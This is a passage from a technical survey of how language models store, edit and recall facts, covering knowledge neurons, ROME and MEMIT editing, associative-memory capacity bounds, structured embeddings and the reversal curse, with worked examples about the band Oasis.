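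Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one neuron in BERT associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". The search narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts, and found them in the same upper layers. Switching off the plural neuron made "these", "two" and "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns without requiring one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

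Switching off such neurons also rarely changed the model's final choice. In the grammar test with the largest effect, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons influence the answer, but the rest of the network usually keeps it from changing.

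Niu and colleagues found different weaknesses in ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge. By the definitions of Calderon and colleagues, a ROME edit can leave a fact encoded but not known, since knowing a fact requires recalling it in different wordings and in both directions. The original fact may have been less fragile, because a model may have learned it from hundreds of differently worded texts, whereas ROME inserts a single association.

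### What an edit leaves unchanged

If someone edited a model to place Oasis's first gig at a club in Liverpool, the model should also stop naming Manchester as the city of the band's debut. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. The table illustrates the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional, fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

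| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas |
| Compositionality I | Include Nicholas's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
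| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother |

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods to five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best but also failed often. Later papers differ on which test is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst results on the two compositionality tests, which require two steps, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest.

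A ripple effect may fail for at least two reasons. The model may store "Oasis made their debut in Manchester" separately from the name of the club, so that editing the club doesn't change the city. The original fact could then still have a precise location. Alternatively, the model may infer the city from the club but be unable to use the edited vector to do so. The better results with prompts suggest that models can draw some of these inferences when they receive the fact in words, so at least some failures probably come from how the edit stores it.

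### Several paths to the same fact

All these edits change weights and then check the output. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and examines which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can answer. In the paper's example, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject is Angela Merkel. A "layer" in this study is a whole block, including both attention and MLP.

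The first of their two operations, lock, copies the name's vectors after a given layer into all later layers, so that those layers can't add anything to the name. The path ends at the earliest layer where the name can be locked and the model still answers "German".

The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen subset of layers. The first chosen layer receives the name's original embeddings, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The skipped layers receive vectors from a run with a different name, such as "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

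To find a path, the researchers jump from the embeddings to the highest layer that preserves the answer, and repeat from there. In their illustration, locking shows that the path can end at layer 9. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves it, and so does a second jump from layer 4 to layer 8. They call a path minimal if removing any of its layers would break the computation. To look for an alternative path, they repeat the search but let it continue as far as the model's last layer.

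They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly.

| Average | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length of the path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

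Layer numbers start at 0 and path lengths include the embedding, so the average length of Qwen's primary paths can equal their average last layer even though some paths skip layers. At least one layer was unnecessary in 33.1% of Llama's primary paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model (35.4% and 32.8%), joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one produced another path that worked.

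The vector at the end of a path was nearly always needed but often not enough. When the researchers replaced it and the name's later vectors with those of another name, both models lost the answer for more than 99% of primary paths. When the later layers received the original vector but all the earlier layers received another name, Llama still gave the right answer for only 55.5% of the facts and Qwen for 44.0%. In many of the other cases, the model had already used the name's earlier vectors to process later words in the prompt. The information a model needs can therefore be spread over several vectors as well as several layers.

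Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why tracing and editing disagree. Since a model needs several transformations to compute an attribute, an edit can succeed by changing one of them, even if the knowledge is somewhere else. This explanation fits the evidence, but they didn't test it by editing the models. The transformations are also necessary only within one path, because a model with a second path might compute the attribute without a given layer. The replacement experiment suggests another reason edits work at so many layers. The model keeps reading from the name after the path has ended, so an edit at a later layer can still change what it reads.

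It is unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes, and the researchers say these paths may be remnants of training. But the step-by-step search can miss valid paths, so there may be more redundancy than they found. A path's position also depends on the method. When skipped layers received a copy of the name's most recent vector instead of vectors from another name, path lengths barely changed, but the average end of the alternative path moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen.

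### Editing masked diffusion models

Researchers developed ROME and its successors for next-token models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models with masked diffusion models of similar size: Llama 3 8B with LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights. In all four, causal tracing with noise found the main effect in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. This effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

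They made the edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. They adapted it by placing one mask token in the prompt for each token of the new object. For example, to change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they searched for a value that made the model predict both words from two masks. Edits again worked best at the subject's last token.

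Almost all the objects in CounterFact are single tokens, so Park and Jo also used facts with longer objects from another dataset, KAMEL. The table gives the percentage of edits that made the model generate the new object. The "corrected" columns give results for a modified version of the method.

| Tokens in the new object | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
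|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The failures occur because the search for the value uses only the state in which the whole object is masked. During generation, a diffusion model fills in one token and then predicts the rest from a partly filled object, a state the edit was not fitted to. Park and Jo tested this with edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked state. When they revealed the first correct token, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the object's length. A next-token model avoids the problem because, during the search, it already predicts each token from the ones before it, as it does during generation.

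The correction reveals random subsets of the object's tokens during the search, so that the value also has to work in partly filled states. It leaves the edited layers and the rule for updating their weights unchanged. Edits to the same weights can therefore produce a fact reliably or unreliably, depending on which states they were fitted to. Paraphrased prompts remained harder even with the correction. For four-token objects, success on paraphrases rose from 14% to 36% in LLaDA and from 20% to 60% in Dream.

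## Two forms of storage: lookup tables and structured embeddings

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never stored the original fact, so editing experiments don't show how the weights stored it. Theorists have worked out two possibilities in detail.

In lookup storage, the vector for "Oasis" is an arbitrary label with no connection to the Boardwalk. The weights of an MLP or attention layer store a separate association for each fact, including one that maps the label and the relation to the venue. In structured storage, the vector for "Oasis" already contains the Boardwalk, along with the objects of other facts about the band, and a small MLP layer picks out the one that the prompt asks for. Both can give the same answers, but altering a fact requires changing the layer's weights in lookup storage and the subject's vector in structured storage.

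### One association per fact

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) analysed lookup storage in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They gave each token a random unit vector with d entries, which stayed fixed during training. Their simplest memory is a d × d matrix, the sum of one outer product per fact.

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to each other, so a matrix whose keys met this condition could hold only d facts. Far more than d random vectors can be nearly at right angles. Each extra fact then adds a little interference, but recall still works if the right object scores higher than every other object in the vocabulary. Nichani and colleagues proved that the matrix can store N facts if d² exceeds N times a power of log N, so capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. A Hopfield network of d neurons has about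 as many weights but stores only about 0.138d random patterns, partly because it has to reproduce every entry of a pattern. The proof assumes that every key has a different object. If many keys share an object, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about d.

They then extended the result to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among filler tokens. Attention heads pick out the subject and the relation, and the model can store the associations in either the attention layer's value matrices or the MLP layer. It can answer every prompt correctly if the number of weights in either place grows about linearly with the number of facts, again apart from logarithmic factors. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers could store as many facts as ordinary ones if the training data repeated each fact enough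 times.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. They also assume that different relations never share an object, so the Boardwalk could not be the site of both a band's first gig and its last.

### The exact limit for one matrix

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, replaced the unspecified power of log N with an exact threshold. For n random pairs of keys and objects in a large d × d matrix, it is

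d² = 2n log n

with natural logarithms. If d² is clearly above this value, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every object correctly, and if d² is clearly below it, almost certainly no matrix does.

A rough calculation explains the formula. If the right object's score is about 1, each wrong object's score behaves like a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation √n/d. The largest of n such numbers is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The right object has the highest score as long as √(2 log n) × √n/d is less than 1, which gives the threshold.

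For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs in a million weights. The plain sum of outer products is less efficient. Barnfield and colleagues could guarantee that it works only when d² is more than 8n log n, which allows up to about 13,200 pairs. To reach the true limit, they reserved a small part of the matrix to correct the pairs that the plain sum gets wrong or nearly wrong.

Each of the 46,500 objects carries log₂ 46,500, or 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.72 bits per weight. That is roughly a third of the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained transformers, which can also use non-linear layers and adjust their embeddings. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the same threshold from a simplified version of the problem and gives numerical evidence that the original is equally hard.

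An overloaded matrix can still rank the right object near the top. Barnfield and colleagues also calculated how many pairs it can hold by this looser standard. For d = 1,000, their formula allows about 123,000 pairs with nearly every right object in the top 1%. This may help explain why the models that Davidson and colleagues tested could verify facts they almost never generated.

### MLP layers built to store facts

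An MLP layer can come closer to the information limit. To store one of V possible objects for each of K keys, a memory needs at least about K log V parameters. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate that the MLP layer of Nichani and colleagues needs K log¹² V. Their own design needs only K log V, provided that the vectors for the objects are well spread out.

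The layer has two parts. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its object, and a decoder, which is a random matrix, expands the code into a full-length vector that scores highest with the right object. The code can be short because a random projection roughly preserves the directions that separate the objects, and the number of entries needed to tell V objects apart is proportional to log V. The code has to be longer if the objects' vectors are crowded together. The encoder's weights come from solving a set of linear equations, and it needs about two parameters per key for each entry of the code.

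In tests, this design used 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier one. MLP layers trained by gradient descent used about 20 times fewer still, so the design matches how a trained layer's size grows with the number of facts, but not its parameter efficiency.

Dugan and colleagues also put a frozen MLP layer that already stored facts into a one-layer transformer, then trained the rest of the model to use the layer by training it on artificial sentences about authors and books. When they replaced the layer with one that stored different facts, the model gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, and its loss on other words rose by only about 3%. This is clear evidence that the model's facts were in the MLP layer. Because the researchers had put them there, however, the result shows that a transformer can work this way but does not show that ordinary training leads to it.

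### Subjects that contain their own answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, allowed the embeddings to change. In their setting there are N subjects and R relations, and each relation pairs every subject with a different object from a shared pool of N. They proved that a one-layer transformer can recall all NR facts with an embedding dimension of

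d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and an MLP layer whose width is also proportional to R log N. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 6R entries to each vector.

The proof gives every object a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each 1 or −1. Randomly chosen codes can keep the dot product of any two different codes to at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself, so the right object always scores highest. A subject's embedding is a stack of R blocks, one per relation, and each block contains the code of the subject's object for that relation. The last entry is reserved for the relation's number.

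Four venues are few enough for codes of two entries:

- the Boardwalk: (1, 1)
- the Haçienda: (1, −1)
- Knebworth: (−1, 1)
- Wembley: (−1, −1)

Relation 1 is "first gig at" and relation 2 is "biggest gig at". The objects for Oasis are the Boardwalk and Knebworth, so the band's embedding is (1, 1, −1, 1, 0). For a question about the biggest gig, attention adds the vectors for the band and the relation. The MLP layer then gives each block ℓ a penalty of p = 2|ℓ − j|, where j is the number of the requested relation, and changes each entry x in the block to

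max(x − p, 0) − max(−x − p, 0)

With a penalty of 0, this leaves x unchanged. With a penalty of 2 or more, it turns both 1 and −1 into 0.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oasis" | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| "biggest gig at" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0 | |
| After the MLP layer | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | |

Adding the two blocks gives (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four codes are 0 for the Boardwalk, −2 for the Haçienda, 2 for Knebworth and 0 for Wembley, so the model outputs "Knebworth". With relation 1, the same steps give (1, 1), the code for the Boardwalk.

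The MLP layer in this example contains no information about Oasis. Changing the first block of the band's embedding to (1, −1) would make the model place its debut at the Haçienda, and adding a new band would require only a new embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues give a second construction in which attention selects the block without an MLP layer. Each relation has its own attention head, which copies the matching block.

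### Freezing the MLP layer and changing the facts

To see whether training finds a solution like this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. In a control, they froze the input embeddings of the subjects and objects at their random starting values. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to store every fact, even with 16 relations, while the control needed 512.

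The gap widened with the number of subjects, N. With 8 relations, the dimension needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of N when the model could learn its embeddings. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N if the MLP layer had a fixed width, and to √N if the layer widened with the embeddings.

They then fitted one linear map per relation to turn a subject's embedding into the vector of its object. For subjects left out of the fitting, the maps gave the right object almost every time if the model had enough dimensions to store the facts. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance.

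The most direct test used these maps to give the model new facts. The researchers drew a new random set of facts. For each subject, they calculated an embedding from which the old maps would return the new objects. They put these embeddings into the trained model and left the rest of it unchanged, including the MLP layer. Without retraining, the model reached what they call substantial accuracy on the new facts, though not perfect accuracy in every configuration. Accuracy in the control stayed near chance.

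Dugan and colleagues did the reverse, changing the facts by swapping the MLP layer. Together, the two experiments show that a small transformer can use either form of storage, depending on which parts are trained.

The models' errors also differed. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, too few dimensions to store everything, the model with learned embeddings was right 59% of the time. In 84% of its errors, it gave an object that belonged to the right subject but a different relation, like answering "Knebworth" when asked about the first Oasis gig. A control model with similar accuracy did this in 39% of its errors, and random guessing would do it in 0.37%.

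### The facts move into the embedding table

The formula for d gives the length of one embedding, but the model needs an embedding for every subject, so structured storage takes far more space than the logarithm in the formula implies. The whole table has about 6NR log₂ N entries, or 6 log₂ N for each fact. Each fact carries only log₂ N bits, so even at one bit per entry, the construction uses about six times the minimum storage.

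The trained models don't exceed the limit either. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the facts contain about 790,000 bits. The model with 128 dimensions has about 1.2 million parameters, nearly nine tenths of them in its input and output tables, so it stores about 0.65 bits per parameter. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the two forms of storage use a similar total number of parameters. Structured storage moves the facts from the MLP layer to the embedding table.

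Moving facts into the embedding table still has a practical advantage, because facts stored there add almost no computation. For every token, a model multiplies by all the weights in an ordinary MLP layer but reads only one row of the table.

### Embeddings that reflect the whole graph of facts

Random facts have no pattern, so an embedding can at best list its subject's own objects. Real facts form a graph that links, for example, bands to venues and venues to other bands. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that embeddings can also reflect links that no training example states (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025).

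Oasis and Happy Mondays both played at the Boardwalk. A structured embedding could store these two facts by giving the Boardwalk the vector (1, 0), Oasis (0.8, 0.6) and Happy Mondays (0.8, −0.6), so that each band has a dot product of 0.8 with the venue. The bands would then also have a dot product of 0.28 with each other, even if no text mentions them together. In a lookup table with unrelated vectors, their dot product would be about zero.

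Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers to memorise the links of a graph with many long arms leading out from a central point. Given the far end of an arm, the model had to name the arm's first point after the centre. If it stored the links in a lookup table, it would have to trace the arm back link by link inside the network, which is very hard to learn without help on the intermediate steps. On graphs with up to 50,000 points, some models reached 100% accuracy on arms that had not appeared in training as whole paths. They could do this because points on the same arm had similar embeddings, so the model only had to find which of the centre's neighbours had the embedding closest to that of the far end.

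The same clusters appeared when the researchers trained models only on single links, so the task of finding paths had not created them. Small networks of several kinds could memorise the links with their embeddings frozen, which rules out a lack of room for a lookup table. Structured storage was not easier to learn either, since on one tiny graph it took about a hundred training steps to form and lookup storage took two. In a simpler two-layer network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the structure to gradient descent's tendency to favour the broadest patterns in the graph, but they have no full explanation for transformers.

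This kind of structure makes recall less exact, because bands with similar vectors interfere with each other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that it could also make facts harder to edit or remove, since each vector is part of many associations.

### Names of several tokens and pretrained models

All these models are small, and the facts they learned are artificial. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for structured storage in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the output vector of the object's first token from the model's vectors at the subject's name, then tested it on other subjects. On T-REx facts that the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

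The probes worked best in the later layers. Each prediction scored 1 if the probe ranked the right token first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On a separate set of facts about people, the average score was 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 at the input embeddings, so much of the structure must form inside the network. The score at the input embeddings may partly reflect clues in the names themselves.

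The embedding table has a row for each token, which makes it hard to store facts about names that span several tokens. "Angela" and "Merkel" are separate tokens that also occur in other people's names, so neither row can be reserved for facts about Angela Merkel. The model has to combine the tokens first. In an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented only the country in the first three layers. It represented the title in the next two layers and Diana herself in the sixth. Even if "Oasis" is a single token, its row has to serve for both the band and an oasis in the desert.

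Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on real facts, with one token per word, so names of several words took several tokens. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but linear probes on its input embeddings found the right object only 71% of the time. In a similar experiment in which every name was a single token, the figure was over 97%.

Pretrained models may well combine the two forms. Early MLP layers could do the lookup, as Geva and colleagues describe, and later layers could select from the result, much like the MLP layer in the worked example. The early layers would still have to store the facts, so the model would not need fewer weights there. The probe results are compatible with this combination but don't establish it. Nobody has yet repeated the freeze-and-swap experiment in a large pretrained model.

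### Models with a separate memory for lookups

If early layers use much of their computation to recognise names, a model might do better with a table for that purpose. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested this idea. At each position, its module, Engram, looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in a very large table of learned vectors. Eight hash functions (fixed formulas that convert a token sequence into a row number) choose the rows for each sequence length. The model then compares the result with its current vector at that position, multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 0 if the two don't fit together, and adds it to the residual stream.

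Engram therefore gives a short name such as "Angela Merkel" its own rows, though other sequences may share them by accident. The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so a computer can fetch the vectors in advance from ordinary memory. Keeping a 100-billion-parameter table there slowed the model by less than 3%.

The comparison model was a mixture of experts, which divides its MLP layers into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of its 72 selectable experts and used their parameters for an Engram table. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a larger Engram table and 39.5 billion parameters in total. The results table gives their scores in percent.

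| Test | Experts only | With Engram | With larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (mostly reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

At equal size, the gain was largest in reasoning and smallest in recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table mainly relieves the early layers, leaving more of the network for other work. As evidence, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model. Smaller models performed best when 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token went to the table and the rest went to experts, so the table complements computation but can't replace it.

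The small gain on PopQA is not surprising, because Engram chooses its rows by the last few words. At the end of "Oasis played their first gig at the", it looks up "at the" and "gig at the", which would fit any band. Rows it looked up near the name could contain the venue, but attention would still have to move that information to the end of the prompt.

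## Why a fact learned in one direction may not be recalled in the other

A linear associative memory that stores a link from the band Oasis to the Boardwalk, a venue, as an outer product works in only one direction. Let k be the key for Oasis and v the value for the venue, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Multiplying the matrix W = v kᵀ by k gives v, so the venue can be recalled from the band, but multiplying it by v gives Wv = v (k · v) = 0. Multiplying v by the transpose of W would return k, but an attention or MLP layer multiplies only by W. A Hopfield network avoids the problem because its weights are the same in both directions.

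A language model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines it for any relation R as handling sentences of the form aRb well but having difficulty with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. For example, the inverse of "played their first gig at" is "hosted the first gig by".

A model's failure to reverse a sentence is a mistake only if the reversed sentence follows from the original. Swapping two names doesn't guarantee this. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Alice likes Bob", which doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice.

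A reverse question can also have several correct answers. If a model names Happy Mondays when asked for a band that played at the Boardwalk, it may still be able to reverse the fact about Oasis. Experiments on the reversal curse avoid this problem by using descriptions that fit only one person. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points this out about the most widely used set of invented facts.

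The curse concerns facts stored in the weights, not facts given in the prompt. In *The Reversal Curse*, the paper that named the problem, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models a statement in the prompt in one order and asked for it in the other. After three worked examples, models of four sizes scored 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.7% in the remaining one.

Multiple-choice questions also supply possible answers, which the model can check by recalling facts in the forward direction. If "Oasis" is an option, the model can recall the band's first venue and compare it with the venue in the question. This may be one reason models did better on WikiProfile's reverse questions in that format.

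### Invented celebrities and real parents

In their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about invented people. For 30 of them, the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, so the models could learn that such statements are reversible.

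The researchers then tested each fact with ten new wordings. When the description had come first in training, the largest model (175 billion parameters) produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, the model produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% score is lower than 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

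A model might have learned a reverse link too weak to produce the right answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data in twelve training runs across four model sizes. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in eleven runs the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. They got the same result with more facts, other training settings and a Llama model. Varied wording made facts much easier to recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but it doesn't help the model recall them in reverse if every version keeps the same order.

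"The Reversal Curse" tested for the effect in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for each parent's child, it gave the celebrity's name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. Because this test included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

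This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated these facts in one order or both. GPT-4 may also have not answered some questions because they were about private individuals, but Llama models that had not been trained to refuse requests showed the same pattern. Large training sets usually contain well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem. Tom Cruise's mother is an exception, because many texts mention her in passing but few start from her.

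Berglund and colleagues also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training texts affect a model's output. In models with up to 52 billion parameters, texts with A before B helped the model produce B from A far more than texts with B before A did. Examples with the English first also mattered much more for translation from English to Mandarin.

### Weights that grow in one direction

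The training objective may explain this asymmetry. When a model trains on "A is B", it is scored on predicting B from A, but never on predicting A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the resulting update adds information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would help the model answer reverse questions later, but it wouldn't reduce the loss on the current sentence.

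Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Their sentences have three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Some pairs of entities appear in both orders, with a different relation token for each, and others appear in only one. In this model, the probability of the last token x depends on the first token x₁ through a table of weights Y:

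p(x given x₁ and the relation) = exp(Y(x, x₁)) / Σ exp(Y(x′, x₁)), with the sum over all tokens x′

Y(B, A) is the weight from the visible token A to B, the token to predict. All the weights start at zero. Training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) and lowers the weights from A to other tokens. If B never appears first in a training sentence, no weight from B changes. The probability of B given A therefore approaches 1, while the probability of A given B stays at 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

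The relation token doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so this model could never learn that one relation is the inverse of another, however many pairs it was trained on in both orders. The experiments with deeper networks are therefore more informative than the theorem. In one of them, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the orders left out of training. When they gave the model a single entity, its scores were large for pairs in the directions it was trained on and close to zero for the other directions.

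A loss that treated both directions equally would remove the asymmetry. Zhu and colleagues argue against using one because a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

### The factorization curse

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem they call the factorization curse. A model has this problem if multiplying its conditional probabilities in different orders gives different probabilities for the same text, as can happen with masked conditionals. A text of D tokens has D! orders, or 362,880 for the nine words of the Oasis sentence. A next-token model can predict perfectly from left to right and still be useless in every other order, because it is trained only from left to right.

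On this view, the remedy is to train on all orders. Kitouni and colleagues compared several ways of doing so on an artificial task in which each key and each value was several tokens long. The models trained on all the key-value pairs and some questions about them, then answered new questions in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
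| Next-token | 100 | 0 |
| Next-token, plus the same text with its tokens reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Masked-token, fixed masking rate | 21 | 22 |
| Masked-token, random masking rate | 100 | 100 |

Training on reversed text failed because reversing a sentence also reverses the words in each name. From a fully reversed sentence about Happy Mondays, the model learns to predict "Mondays" and then "Happy", but to answer a reverse question it must predict "Happy" first.

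Fixed-rate masking failed even with bidirectional attention, partly because it rarely hides a whole name. BERT's procedure had the same weakness with multi-word answers in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. For a name of three tokens and an object of one, a masking rate of 15% hides the whole name and leaves the object visible in 0.15³ × 0.85, or about 0.3%, of cases. Masked diffusion, which uses random masking rates, does so in 5% of cases.

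Random-rate masking worked less well on more realistic data. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, it recovered 68% of full names from birth dates, compared with 0% for next-token training. Reverse accuracy was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

Kitouni and colleagues built WikiReversal from real Wikipedia passages in which the subject of a fact comes before its object. Mistral 7B, a next-token model fine-tuned on these passages, answered 21% of forward questions and 5.2% of reverse questions. Its reverse accuracy was about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning hardly improved it. Among 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch, next-token training scored 14% on forward questions and 4.3% on reverse questions, while random-rate masking scored 11% and 7.9%. Masking narrowed the gap, but almost half of the narrowing came from its lower forward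 score.

### Reversing the text but not the names

Training on reversed text can help if names stay intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order with chosen phrases such as names left unreversed. These models did better than ordinary ones on standard tests when both had the same amount of original data, and far better on reversal tests when both had the same amount of compute. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens and many appear in only one order.

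Before text is reversed for training, someone has to identify the names in it, and the model has to be able to distinguish reversed text from ordinary text. Kitouni and colleagues tested the second requirement with chains of three entities linked by a relation that isn't symmetric, such as "is the parent of". When reversed and ordinary text looked alike, the model gave the entity on the wrong side of the chain 44% of the time. Adding marker tokens around the reversed text reduced this to zero.

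Reverse training puts B before A, so it directly trains the model to make the missing prediction, A from B. The effect of masked training is harder to explain, because masking never changes the word order.

### From a gap on the left to a gap on the right

If a masked diffusion model trains on "A is B" with A hidden, it learns to fill the gap in "___ is B". To answer a reverse question, it must complete "B is ___". Both tasks require predicting A from B, but B comes after the gap in the training sentence and before it in the question. The training objective does not require a model that has learned the first task to be able to do the second.

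Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the transfer by splitting the prediction into storage and routing. Their model has one attention layer and no MLP layer. If i is the masked position and α(i, k) is the attention it gives to position k, the scores for all possible answers are

scores at i = U Σ α(i, k) V E xₖ

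Here xₖ is the token at position k, written as a list with a single 1, E is the embedding table, V is the value matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. The three matrices combine into one table, Y = U V E, with an entry for every pair of tokens. A visible token B at position j therefore adds

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

to the score of A. The attention weight depends on where the two tokens are. Y(A, B) doesn't, as long as the model encodes position only in its queries and keys. Most current models meet this condition because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and leave the values alone.

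Suppose "Oasis" is hidden in a training sentence that mentions the Boardwalk once. A training step of size η changes the stored entry by

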